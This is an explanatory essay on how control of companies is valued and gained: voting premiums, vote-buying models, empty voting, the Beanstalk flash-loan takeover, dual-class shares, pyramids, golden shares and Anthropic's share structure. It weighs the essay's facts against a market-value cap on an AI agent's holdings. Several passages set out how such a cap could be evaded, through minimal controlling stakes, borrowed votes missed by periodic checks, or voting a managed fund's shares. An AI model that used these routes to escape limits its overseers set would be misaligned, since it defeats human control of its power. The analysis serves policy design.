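Votes can appear to have a negative price. In 27 of the 40 studies, some companies' voting shares sold for less than their non-voting shares. The usual explanation is that the voting shares are harder to trade. Lease and colleagues suggest that buyers might also fear lawsuits from non-voting shareholders over past self-dealing. At Arkansas Natural Gas, the shares with better voting rights sold at a discount well before US regulators took legal action on behalf of the other shareholders.

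The choice of formula can change the answer just as much. Bigelli and Croci calculated the value of votes in Italy in three ways and got 45.58%, 20.35% and 1.30%. Non-voting shares there often pay higher dividends, which raises their price and hides part of what investors pay for votes. Breugem and Corvino (2021) modeled how Italian shareholders build and keep large blocks, and estimated that control benefits are worth only 2% of a company's equity, or 4% of the block. That is hard to reconcile with Zingales's figure of more than 60%, although his came from a single case and Italian companies may have changed a lot in between.

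Control premiums vary. For a controlling block of a listed company, a premium worth 2% to 30% of the company's equity seems a reasonable starting guess, depending mostly on the country.

### Law, taxes and newspapers

Private benefits are smaller where outsiders can stop a controlling shareholder from taking them. Across their 39 countries, Dyck and Zingales found lower control premiums where the law protected minority shareholders well and the authorities enforced it. Premiums were also lower where more people read newspapers, companies paid the taxes they owed and product markets were competitive. When they analyzed these factors together, newspaper circulation and tax compliance mattered most.

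A controlling shareholder who sells the company's products too cheaply to another business is also hiding profits from the tax authority. As Chicago Booth explains, the government is in effect a minority shareholder in every listed company. Unlike most shareholders, it may prosecute even when the case costs more than it recovers, to deter others.

Countries with good courts also tend to have honest taxpayers and an active press, so the effects of these factors can't be separated precisely in a sample of 39 countries. But buyers from countries with weak investor protection paid more for control, which suggests that owners continue to extract private benefits when they buy companies abroad. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2007 and found that investor protection still mattered and that private benefits had fallen significantly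 over time.

Changes in specific rules provide better evidence, because researchers can compare the same market before and after. Some rules require a bidder for control to treat all share classes equally. According to Levit and colleagues, Maynes found in 1996 that such rules cut a dual-class premium of 8.22% by about two percentage points.

Karakas and Mohseni (2021), in *Staggered Boards and the Value of Voting Rights*, studied companies that elect only some of their directors each year, which slows the replacement of the board. These companies had higher voting premiums, measured with options, and the premiums fell after court rulings that weakened staggered boards.

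Takeover rules also change which deals people make. In Britain, anyone who buys 30% or more of a company has to offer the same terms to the other shareholders. More than a quarter of the British blocks in Dyck and Zingales's sample were between 29% and 30%.

### Counting the premium towards a cap

Suppose an agent buys 51% of a company whose equity is worth $1 billion at the ordinary share price. The block would cost $510 million without a premium. If control is worth 14% of equity, the international average, the agent pays $650 million. At the unadjusted US figure of 1.8%, it pays $528 million. A regulator who counted the full purchase price would be counting $140 million for control in the first case and $18 million in the second, although the agent can choose the company's directors in both.

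The adjustment is smallest where investor protection is strongest. Good courts and tax inspectors stop a majority owner from taking money out of the company at other shareholders' expense, but they generally leave the owner free to close a factory, abandon a product or turn away a customer.

Every method in this section measures part of what control is worth to its buyers and sellers, so none of them captures harm to outsiders that an owner could not profit from. If a company's owner could cost its customers $5 billion by halting production, the company may still have the same measured premium as one whose customers could all switch to other suppliers.

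## Why can votes be cheap when a majority decides everything?

A majority of the votes decides who runs a company, but one vote changes the result only when the others split almost evenly. Small shareholders rarely expect that to happen, so they have little reason to ask much for their votes. Individual votes can therefore sell for almost nothing, even when a majority is worth a great deal.

### Power with 49%, 49% and 2%

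Suppose Ana and Ben each own 49% of a company's votes and Cleo owns 2%. Nobody has a majority, but any two of them do, so Cleo is as useful a partner as Ana or Ben.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures a shareholder's voting power. If shareholders join a coalition one at a time, the one whose votes take the total above half is pivotal. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that shareholder is pivotal.

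| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | 49, 98, 100 | Ben |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | 49, 51, 100 | Cleo |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | 49, 98, 100 | Ana |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | 49, 51, 100 | Cleo |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | 2, 51, 100 | Ana |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | 2, 51, 100 | Ben |

Ana, Ben and Cleo are each pivotal in two of the six possible voting orders, so each has a power index of one third. If the company is worth $1 billion and every share has one vote, Cleo's 2% stake costs $20 million at market prices and Ana's 49% stake costs $490 million. If Ana then buys another 1.5% from Ben for $15 million, she has a majority, so her index rises to 1 and the others fall to zero.

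The index treats every order as equally likely, which is often wrong. Cleo has no power if Ana and Ben always vote together, and decides every vote if they never agree.

The same method works for one large shareholder facing thousands of small ones. Let the large shareholder have a fraction a of the votes, where a is less than half. The small shareholders join in a steady stream and the large one joins at a random moment. The large shareholder is pivotal if the small ones who have already joined hold between ½ − a and ½ of the votes. That range has width a, out of a total of 1 − a, so the index is

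a ÷ (1 − a).

A 20% stake has an index of 25%, and a 40% stake has an index of 67%.

In *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?* (1995), Zingales used this kind of reasoning to predict vote prices in US companies. Zingales hypothesized that small investors pay for votes because someone fighting for control might later pay extra for them. The expected payment depends on how likely a vote is to be pivotal in such a fight and on the private benefits the winner could take. Zingales used a Shapley value for small shareholders as a group to estimate how often they would be pivotal. Simple measures of the two factors explained up to 30% of the variation in the voting premium across companies and over time.

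Suppose control of a company would bring private benefits of $60 million. Small shareholders hold 30 million votes, and there is a 10% chance that rivals will fight for control and pay them $30 million extra for those votes. Each vote is then worth about 10 cents. If one shareholder acquires 51% of the votes, no rival can win, so the price of a vote falls to about zero, even though control is still worth $60 million to that shareholder.

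Hauser and Lauterbach give two reasons why controlling shareholders might not buy votes even when the market prices them too low. Trades can upset the balance within a controlling group, and some members may already have too much of their wealth in the company. So the market price can stay close to what votes are worth to small investors, who know less than insiders.

The Shapley-Shubik index also helps explain what buyers pay for large blocks of shares. *Shareholders' voting power and block transaction premia* (1996) found that block premiums in Italian companies were correlated with the indexes of both the buyer and the seller. This fits the idea that shareholders divide the private benefits according to how often each is pivotal. *Controlling non-controlling shareholders* proposes that courts use the index to decide whether someone without a majority has effective control, which the law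 defines only vaguely.

### The price of one more vote

Zingales's explanation depends on a contest for control. Levit and colleagues show that votes can have a price even without one, and they use their model to explain why that price is a poor guide to power.

In the model, many small shareholders and one large shareholder without a majority trade shares and then vote on a proposal. Before voting, everyone sees the same evidence about whether the proposal is good, but some need stronger evidence than others to vote yes. Unlike the large shareholder, each small shareholder can't affect the result or the share price, so they trade only on what they think a share is worth.

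Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a proposal needs more than 50 votes to pass. Nine small shareholders own ten shares each. To support the proposal, the first needs evidence of strength 1, the second needs strength 2, and so on up to 9. The large shareholder owns the remaining ten shares and needs strength 2. Evidence of strength 4 brings only 50 votes, one short of a majority, and strength 5 brings 60. The result therefore always matches the vote of the shareholder who needs strength 5, whom Levit and colleagues call the median voter.

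The large shareholder now starts buying.

| Large shareholder's shares | Sellers, by evidence needed | Evidence needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | None | 5 |
| 30 | 8 and 9 | 3 |
| 40 | 7, 8 and 9 | 2 |
| 50 | 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 2 |

It matters who sells. If the large shareholder had bought the first 20 shares from the shareholders who need evidence of strength 1 and 2, the proposal would still need evidence of strength 5 to pass. In the model, the strongest opponents sell the most because they value the shares least when they expect the proposal to pass, so the large shareholder both gains votes and removes opponents.

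With 40 shares, the large shareholder is the median voter and gets their preferred result every time, even without a majority. Suppose moving the requirement from 5 to 3 was worth $6 million to the large shareholder, and moving it from 3 to 2 was worth another $2 million. The extra votes were worth $8 million in total, but the voting premium is now zero because one more share would not change the result.

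In general, the premium in the model is

voting premium = k × (shift in the median voter from one more share) × (gain on the large shareholder's stake − extra cost of the shares bought).

The gain and the extra cost are both measured per unit of shift, and k depends on trading costs. In the simplest case, k is one half.

A large shareholder with moderate views needs few extra shares to become the median voter, so the voting premium is zero. A large shareholder with extreme views would have to buy many more, which would push up the share price, and may stop before becoming the median voter. Another vote would then still be useful, so the premium is positive. A high premium can therefore be a sign that the largest shareholder does not yet have control.

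The premium can also be negative when small shareholders gain more from the large one's purchases than the large one does. Suppose the large shareholder dislikes a proposal and most small shareholders dislike it even more. Buying shares makes the proposal less likely to pass, so the small shareholders demand a higher price. Say the large shareholder starts with 2 million shares and is buying 10 million more. A small shift in the median voter makes each share worth 1 cent more to the large shareholder but raises the price by 2 cents. The large shareholder gains 12 million × $0.01 = $120,000 but pays an extra 10 million × $0.02 = $200,000. The votes make buying less attractive, so the large shareholder buys less and the voting shares trade below otherwise equal shares without votes.

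The model also implies that a conflict of interest is not enough to create a premium. If the large shareholder wants to take money out of the company and all the small shareholders object equally, the small shareholders all vote the same way, so a few more shares make no difference and the premium is zero.

The evidence partly fits the model. In their review of earlier studies, Levit and colleagues report that votes are worth little both when ownership is very dispersed and when one shareholder has a majority. But *De Facto Voting Power and the Value of Voting Rights* finds higher voting premiums at companies where fewer shareholders vote. If only 60% of the shares vote, a 20% stake has a third of the votes cast, so investors do seem to pay for effective voting power. To test whether turnout causes the difference, the paper uses a 2010 rule change that stopped brokers from voting in director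 elections for clients who had given no instructions. These findings are compatible with the model, because low turnout can make an extra vote more useful, but they don't show that the premium rises as a single shareholder becomes dominant.

### A bribe that costs almost nothing

If someone could buy votes separately from shares, small shareholders in this model would sell their votes for an arbitrarily small price. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a buyer can sometimes get votes almost for free, even from people who all strongly oppose the result.

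In Dal Bó's example, a property developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbors, and the sale would leave all three worse off. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that person's vote decides the outcome.

The trick works just as well on larger groups. Suppose 101 people vote on a proposal that would cost each of them $100. A buyer promises each person $101 for a yes vote that turns out to be pivotal and one cent for any other yes vote. A voter who thinks through the possibilities finds this:

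| Yes votes among the other 100 | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49 or fewer (the proposal fails anyway) | +$0.01 | $0 |
| Exactly 50 (this vote decides) | −$100 + $101 = +$1 | $0 |
| 51 or more (the proposal passes anyway) | −$99.99 | −$100 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so everyone does it. No vote is then pivotal, so the buyer pays $1.01 for a decision that costs the voters $10,100. Talking it over beforehand doesn't help, because a person who promises to vote no still does better by voting yes. The buyer could save 49 cents by making the offer to only 52 people, since none of them would be pivotal either.

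A single member with the power to decide alone would want at least $100 to accept the same loss, so bribing this group of 101 people costs about a hundredth as much.

The buyer must look able to pay, because if exactly 51 people voted yes, all of them would be pivotal and the buyer would owe $5,151. But when the plan works, the buyer keeps that money and can use it to back the same promise at the next vote. While the buyer held the money, a market-value cap would count the same $5,151 no matter how many decisions it had helped to buy.

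### What makes the bribe more expensive

The nearly free bribe requires many favorable conditions. Dal Bó relaxes them one at a time, and the resulting formulas give these approximate prices for the 101 voters.

| Situation | Least the buyer must spend |
| --- | --- |
| The original offer | $1.01 |
| A yes vote also costs each voter $5 in conscience or reputation | $505 |
| The buyer must pay the same for every yes vote, pivotal or not | $5,100 |
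| Votes are secret, so the buyer can pay only according to the result | $5,100 |
| The proposal needs unanimous support | $10,100 |
| Any one voter can insist on unanimity before the vote | $10,100 |

Dal Bó (2007), the published version of *Bribing Voters*, stresses that the buyer must be able to reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Secret voting prevents this, so it protects voters well when they care mainly about the decision. When voters answer to well-informed constituents, as legislators sometimes do, public votes can be just as safe and let constituents remove anyone who takes bribes. Unanimity is the most expensive rule to corrupt, but it lets any one person block a good proposal.

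Voters must also believe the promise. A court is unlikely to make a briber pay, but a buyer who returns every year could build a reputation for paying. Voters could protect themselves with a binding contract that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others, say, $200. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties do something similar. Competition from rival buyers also stops votes from being nearly free, though they can remain so if rivals have to pay even a little to enter the contest.

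Dal Bó assumes that voters will vote yes if doing so leaves them better off however the others vote. With simpler bribes, a voter's best choice often depends on what the others do, and the price depends on which outcome the buyer expects. *Buying voters* (2024) cautiously assumes that committee members settle into the stable pattern of voting most likely to reject the proposal. Consider a committee of three in which each member's private loss could be anywhere from $0 to $100. A buyer who makes all three the same offer has to pay each of them slightly more than $29.63 to be sure of winning, or about $89 in total. The decision is no longer nearly free, but the buyer still pays much less than the $150 the members would lose between them on average.

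Dal Bó offers the model as one explanation for why interest groups seem to gain so much from politics for so little money. In a 2003 study of US interest groups, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found benefits that averaged around 10,000 times what the groups spent. This gap is weak evidence for conditional bribes in particular, since groups can influence politicians in many other ways.

### Why small shareholders refuse to sell

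People who are never pivotal may sell their votes cheaply. Oddly, a similar reason explains why takeovers often aren't cheap.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained the problem in 1980. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and a bidder who could run it better would make them worth $15. The bidder offers $12. A small shareholder assumes that their own decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds. If it fails, the share is worth $10 either way. If it succeeds, keeping the share brings $15 and selling it brings $12, so the shareholder keeps it. When everyone reasons like this, the bid fails, although selling would have made them all $2 a share better off.

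This is the free-rider problem in takeovers. To succeed, the bidder has to offer about $15, which leaves no gain to cover the cost of the bid. The negative voting premium comes from a milder form of free-riding.

Dal Bó's voters and these shareholders both ignore their own effect on the outcome. The voters accept a cent because they give up only a vote that probably won't matter, but the shareholders would also give up part of the company's future profits, so they hold out for nearly all of the improvement.

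Grossman and Hart saw that a bidder can overcome the problem through private benefits. If the law lets the new owner divert $2 a share, the remaining shares will be worth only $13 after the takeover, so a bid of $13 can succeed. A bidder who already owns some shares can also profit when those shares rise in value.

But free riding does not protect shareholders from a bidder who would damage the company. Suppose the shares trade at $10 and would fall to $6 under the new owner, who offers $8 and will return the shares if too few people sell. A small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed would rather have $8 than $6. If it fails, they get their shares back and lose nothing by having offered to sell. So the shareholders may sell a company worth $10 a share for $8, because none of them expects their own decision to change the outcome. In this example, the harmful bidder pays much less than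 the one who would improve the company. This is a problem for a market-value cap, which would count the harmful takeover as the smaller purchase.

Both examples assume that all the shareholders are small. Someone with 20% of the shares knows that the bid may depend on them and can bargain accordingly.

### Borrowed votes and empty votes

Someone who wants votes but not profits can avoid the free-rider problem by borrowing shares, often for very little. According to Levit and colleagues, the existing theories of separate vote markets all predict a negligible price, but for different reasons. In some, lenders don't expect their votes to change the outcome. In another, as Christoffersen and colleagues also suggested, lenders want better-informed investors to vote in their place.

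It matters a lot which of these explanations is right. Lending votes to better-informed investors could improve a company's decisions if those investors want the company to do well. But shareholders who lend because they think their votes don't matter would lend to anyone, including someone who profits when the company does badly.

The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black call it "empty voting" when an investor has more votes than economic interest in a company. One of their main examples began in 2004, when the drug company Mylan agreed to buy a rival, King Pharmaceuticals, at a price well above its market value. The hedge fund Perry owned shares in King, so it stood to gain from the deal. It bought about 9.9% of Mylan and used derivatives to cancel out nearly all of its exposure to Mylan's share price. Perry could then vote for the deal with little to lose on its Mylan shares if Mylan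 overpaid. The companies abandoned the deal in 2005, before Mylan's shareholders voted.

A cap that counts assets without subtracting debts or hedges would have counted Perry's Mylan shares in full. Borrowed shares are harder to catch because an investor needs them only on the record date, so a regulator who checks holdings at the end of each quarter would probably miss them.

### Borrowing a majority for a few seconds

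Votes on a blockchain can be even easier to borrow. Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project whose users could vote to change its software, including the part that held its funds. They received votes for depositing certain assets.

In April 2022 an attacker used flash loans to take over the Beanstalk project. A flash loan must be repaid within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, so lenders will advance huge sums without checking who the borrower is. Within seconds, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker, and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost roughly $180 million, of which the attacker kept about $80 million.

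The attacker paid only fees to use the votes, and the fees were tiny compared with the funds the votes controlled. Small holders had no chance to refuse, because the software created new votes for anyone who made a deposit. The project could have prevented this by counting only votes that people held before the proposal, since a flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction.

Blockchains could also make conditional bribes easier, though Beanstalk's attacker did not need them. Many blockchain votes are public, and a program can hold the buyer's money and pay it out automatically according to the result. That would remove two of the main obstacles in Dal Bó's model: secret voting and unenforceable promises.

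A $500 million cap on the market value of holdings would have prohibited the Beanstalk attack only if it applied at every moment. During the transaction, the attacker held about $1 billion of borrowed assets. A regulator checking at the end of the day would have found only the roughly $80 million the attacker had taken.

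## How small a stake can control a company?

The Beanstalk attacker needed a majority of the votes for only a few seconds. Founders and families usually want to keep a majority for decades, and they can lawfully do so in several ways while owning a small part of the company.

### Ten votes a share

Suppose one owner holds a fraction x of a company's equity in shares with k votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The owner's part of the votes is

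kx ÷ (kx + 1 − x),

which passes one half when x is greater than 1 ÷ (k + 1). With ten-vote shares, the owner needs just over one eleventh of the equity. The ten-vote stake described at the start, 10% of a $10 billion company, therefore carries 100 of every 190 votes, or 52.6%.

| Votes on each of the owner's shares | Equity needed for a majority (just over) | Largest company that $1 billion can control (just under) |
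| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | $2 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | $11 billion |
| 20 | 4.8% | $21 billion |
| 100 | 1.0% | $101 billion |

The last column assumes that both classes sell at the same price. High-vote shares in the United States cost about 5% more on average, which lowers the figures only slightly.

There is no minimum stake if the other shares have no votes. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis point out in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (2000) that a company can attach all its votes to any fraction of its equity, however small, unless the law forbids it. One of their examples is Investor, the holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7% of the equity.

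Most controlling owners keep a larger stake than they need for control. Bebchuk and colleagues cite a 1985 study by DeAngelo and DeAngelo, in which insiders at dual-class companies held a median of 56.9% of the votes and 24% of the equity. Dual-class share structures are becoming more common. Kim and colleagues report that over 40% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had two classes of shares.

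### Companies that own companies

A pyramid is a chain of companies in which each one controls the next. Suppose only the bottom company has a business, worth $10 billion. Each company above it owns just over half of the one below, and one person owns just over half of the top company.

| Companies in the chain | Top owner's part of the profits | Value of the top owner's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
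| 1 | 50% | $5 billion |
| 2 | 25% | $2.5 billion |
| 3 | 12.5% | $1.25 billion |
| 4 | 6.25% | $625 million |

The top owner can choose the directors at every level. With four companies in the chain, an owner subject to a $1 billion cap could control a business worth almost $16 billion, unless the cap counted controlled assets in full. If ten-vote shares let the owner control each company with only one eleventh of its equity, an owner with $1 billion could control a business worth almost $121 billion through a chain of two companies.

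Cross-ownership can let a person control companies with a small stake, without a company at the top. Suppose two companies each own 46% of the other and the same person owns 5% of both. If that person also directs how the companies vote, the person has 51% of the votes in each. Only 54% of each company's shares belong to anyone outside the pair, so the person's claim on the profits is 5 ÷ 54, or about 9%. Cross-ownership can also make it hard to see who is in charge, which would matter to a regulator trying to enforce a cap.

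In practice, owners often control a company through a chain of holdings in which at least one stake is less than half. In the mid-1990s, Peter Munk was chairman and chief executive of the mining company Barrick Gold. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traces his stake through a company called Horsham, which owned 16.3% of Barrick. Munk had 79.7% of Horsham's votes but only 7.3% of its capital, which gave him a claim on about 1.2% of Barrick's profits.

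La Porta and colleagues traced the ownership of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies. They followed each chain of shareholders to its end and counted someone as a controlling owner if every link carried more than 20% of the votes. By this test, 36% of the companies had no controlling owner, families controlled 30% and governments 18%. Of the companies with a controlling owner, 26% were in pyramids. Shares with extra votes mattered less, since an owner needed an average of 18.6% of a company's capital to get 20% of its votes.

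The results depend on the cutoff. At 10%, the proportion of companies without a controlling owner falls to 24%, and Barrick counts as family-controlled. *Corporate Control around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2016) used the Shapley-Shubik index instead of a fixed cutoff and covered more than 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries. It found that controlling owners were most common in countries with French-style civil law and least common in common-law countries.

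### Do 737 shareholders control most of the world's big companies?

In *The network of global corporate control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston tried to measure control across the world economy. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and followed ownership links up to their shareholders and down to the companies they partly owned. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders, connected by a million links.

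They then had to turn ownership into control. Their main rule gives a shareholder with more than 50% of a company full control and gives everyone else none. A shareholder's network control is

the sum, over all companies it controls, of (the company's revenue + the company's own network control).

If A owns 60% of B and B owns 60% of C, A gets credit for all the revenue of both B and C, although it has a claim on only 36% of C's profits. When companies own one another, the same revenue could be counted many times, so Vitali and colleagues designed an algorithm to prevent this.

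Vitali and colleagues found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. A core group of 147 corporations held nearly 40%, and three quarters of the core were financial firms. Barclays, a bank, held the most, about 4%. They called the group a "super-entity" but noted that no study had shown whether its members ever acted together.

Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, object that the majority rule gives no influence to shareholders below the threshold, and that a large flow of control towards a shareholder doesn't necessarily mean that the shareholder has real power to decide anything.

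Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, give an example of what the rule can miss. Bo owns 40% of a company, Cy owns 30%, and a second company, Delta, owns the other 30%. Cy also owns half of Delta. Cy has no stake above 50%, so the majority rule gives Cy no control. But if Cy gets their way at Delta, they direct 60% of the votes in the first company. Mizuno and colleagues treat this as having a probability of one half. Otherwise, they give each of the three owners an equal chance of prevailing. Cy's chance of control is therefore

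½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.

When they applied this approach to 49 million companies in 2016, financial institutions looked less powerful and governments more powerful than in the earlier study.

Vitali and colleagues had tested two softer rules themselves, and found that 80% of the control was held by 763 shareholders under one and 648 under the other, instead of 737. The finding that a few shareholders hold most of the control therefore seems fairly solid, but it is much less certain who they are and how much they could really decide.

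Many of the top names, such as Vanguard and State Street, invest other people's money, and researchers disagree about how much such firms use the power their shares give them. Mizuno and colleagues cite a finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together were the largest owner of 88% of the companies in the S&P 500 index in 2015, though their stakes rarely exceeded 10%. A cap that counted only an AI agent's own assets would not cover this kind of power, because an agent that managed a large fund could vote billions of dollars' worth of shares without owning any of them.

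### Why small owners choose differently

A controller with a small stake bears little of the cost of a bad decision. Bebchuk and colleagues show how quickly this can distort what a company does. Suppose it can choose only one of two projects. The first is worth $100 million in total, including $3 million in private benefits for the controller. The second has no private benefits. A controller with a fraction a of the profits will choose the second only if its extra value is greater than

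private benefit × (1 − a) ÷ a.

The same reasoning applies to selling an asset. In the table below, the asset is worth $100 million to the company and its controller together, including $5 million in private benefits.

| Controller's part of the profits | Second project must be worth more than | Controller sells the asset only for more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $100 million | $100 million |
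| 50% | $103 million | $105 million |
| 12.5% | $121 million | $135 million |
| 10% | $127 million | $145 million |
| 6.25% | $145 million | $175 million |

Cutting a controller's stake from 100% to 50% has little effect on how they run the company, but the effect is large when the stake falls from 50% to 10%. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies whose controllers hold small stakes to hoard cash, keep growing and refuse good offers from buyers.

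A market-value cap could make this worse. An agent near its limit that wanted to control more companies would have a reason to hold only the smallest stake that gave it control of each, and so would care less how well each one did.

Kim and colleagues offer a partial defense of small-stake control. Founders may work harder on a company if they know that shareholders can't remove them later, and part of their reward is the private benefits they expect. When companies switched to two classes of shares, their ratio of market value to assets rose compared with that of similar companies that kept one class. The gain had essentially disappeared after ten years, but the companies continued to produce more patents.

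### Control with no equity at all

A limited partnership separates control from money by contract. The general partner makes the decisions and is liable for the partnership's debts. The limited partners supply most of the money and usually have no vote on ordinary business. A buyout fund might raise $9.8 billion from limited partners and $200 million from its general partner, who would then choose the directors of the companies the fund bought. But most such funds close after a set number of years, and the limited partners can often remove a general partner for serious misconduct.

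A golden share gives its holder special rights, usually vetoes, that don't depend on owning any of the company's equity. S&P Global describes golden shares as rare in the United States and more common in Europe.

The US government received a golden share in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. The law firm Cravath, citing media reports, describes it as a single share that gives no economic benefit and that the government cannot sell or transfer. According to The Sun's *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors*, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, change its name, send jobs abroad, cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment, or close plants before certain dates. The government may also appoint one director.

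President Trump or someone he designates holds these powers while he is in office. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold them, PublicSource reports. According to The Spokesman-Review, Nippon wanted the share to expire after perhaps three or four years, but officials insisted that it last forever.

A valuer would probably put the market value of the government's share at or near zero, because nobody can buy it and it pays nothing. Yet Nippon might pay a great deal to cancel it, and a rival steelmaker might pay a great deal to use it. Market value leaves out what the share is worth to these particular buyers. The share still gives much less power than a majority of the votes, because the government can block certain decisions but cannot choose the chief executive or most of the board.

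The AI company Anthropic has divided control between two special shares. According to its October 2026 filing to go public, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company's seven co-founders hold it through Founder LLC, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of them can decide how to vote it. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that neither share carries economic rights.

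Public investors will buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and 49.9% of the votes in total. When a decision needs a simple majority, all the Class A shareholders together have a Shapley-Shubik index of zero, which means their votes cannot change the outcome.

The co-founders' special vote does not depend on the shares they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million Class A shares for each of them. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that their vote would not shrink as their economic stake did.

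The Class F share pays no dividends, so a valuer who looked only at its income would consider it worthless. But suppose someone could buy it with all its votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation for Anthropic of $1.5 trillion. If control is worth 1.8% to 3.5% of equity, as the US estimates from block sales suggest, the share would fetch $27 billion to $53 billion. This is a very rough guess, and probably too high, because the trust would still elect most of the directors.

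The filing justifies the Class F share by describing the co-founders as especially well suited to look after the company's mission, so selling the share would defeat its purpose. The Class T share might also be valuable to someone who wanted to choose Anthropic's board, but the trust exists to serve the mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. KSL reports that the filing covers the possibility that someone not bound by the mission acquires Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

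### What holds a controller back

The law limits what someone with a majority of the votes can do. Directors have fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. US courts can also hold a controlling shareholder liable for unfair deals with the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

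Lenders often have stronger protection than small shareholders. A loan agreement can forbid specific kinds of misbehavior. If the company breaks the agreement, the lender can demand early repayment, and the controller may lose the company as a result. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that a controller might even borrow to reassure other investors. They also warn that banks with close ties to a family or business group may not monitor it carefully.

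Reputation matters to controllers who want to raise more money. Bebchuk and colleagues describe the case of Menatep, a Russian firm accused of stripping profits from subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. When Menatep then bought another oil company, the share price of that company's subsidiary fell sharply because investors feared the same treatment.

Staff can refuse to cooperate. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The board could legally dismiss him, but not without risking most of the company's value. Staff would be a weaker check on a company where AI systems did most of the work.

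These restraints vary a lot between countries, and legal protection tends to be weakest where small-stake control is most common. La Porta and colleagues found pyramids at 31% of controlled companies in countries with poor shareholder protection, compared with 18% in countries with good protection.

In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel consider a more direct remedy, requiring controllers to keep a minimum fraction of the equity. If that minimum were 10%, counted through any chain of companies, an agent with a $1 billion cap could control companies worth at most $10 billion in total. Golden shares would need an exemption because their holders own no equity.

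## How can a cheap input give its supplier power over costly products?

A supplier can have power over companies without any formal say in them, because they need what it sells. The founders, families and governments in the earlier examples did have a formal say, through votes, a contract or a special share.

The imaginary sole supplier's part makes up 1% of the costs of industries that sell $100 billion of goods a year. If the supplier doubles its price, those industries' costs rise by about 1%, which most of them could absorb. But if it stops deliveries, they may be unable to make anything.

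*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the supply chains behind AI hardware, separates the effect of a rise in an input's price from the effect of losing the input altogether. A 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by 1% times the input's share of that cost. The metal gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price barely changes that cost. But a manufacturer that needs gallium can't make the chip if it can't get any, however much it is willing to pay.

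### When do sales measure importance?

Under Hulten's theorem, a small disruption to an industry in a competitive economy lowers total output by the industry's productivity loss times its sales as a share of total output. If an industry's sales are 4% of total output and it becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by 4% of 1%, or 0.04%.

Baqaee's essay for the Society for Economic Dynamics explains why losing a small amount of an input in a competitive market costs about the price of the missing units, whichever buyer goes without. Every buyer is in the position of the household that loses one of its five buckets of water.

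Hulten's theorem supports a market-value cap. Sales differ from market value, but the two usually rise together, so an owner who could cause only small disruptions would have power roughly in line with the value of the business.

The theorem holds only under perfect competition, though, and real suppliers are often worth more to their customers than the customers pay them. Under perfect competition, losing 1% of suppliers would have no effect on a manufacturer's unit costs, but Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lost that share, their unit costs rose by about 0.3% and stayed higher.

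### Electricity and Walmart

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) extends Hulten's theorem to large disruptions. It compares electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US output, so a small loss of productivity in either should do the same damage.

A large loss would affect Walmart and electricity differently. Walmart's shoppers can go to another store, so its sales share would fall. Most users of electricity have no good alternative, so they would bid up the price, and electricity's sales share would rise sharply.

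Baqaee and Farhi show that Hulten's theorem leaves out this change in the sales share. A good correction for a moderately large disruption is to use the average of the sales shares before and after it, instead of the share before.

Oil sales rose from 2% of world output in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after several cuts in supply. The average of the two shares is 5%, two and a half times the 1972 share. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with 0.23% under Hulten's theorem, which uses only the initial share.

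### A part that is 1% of costs

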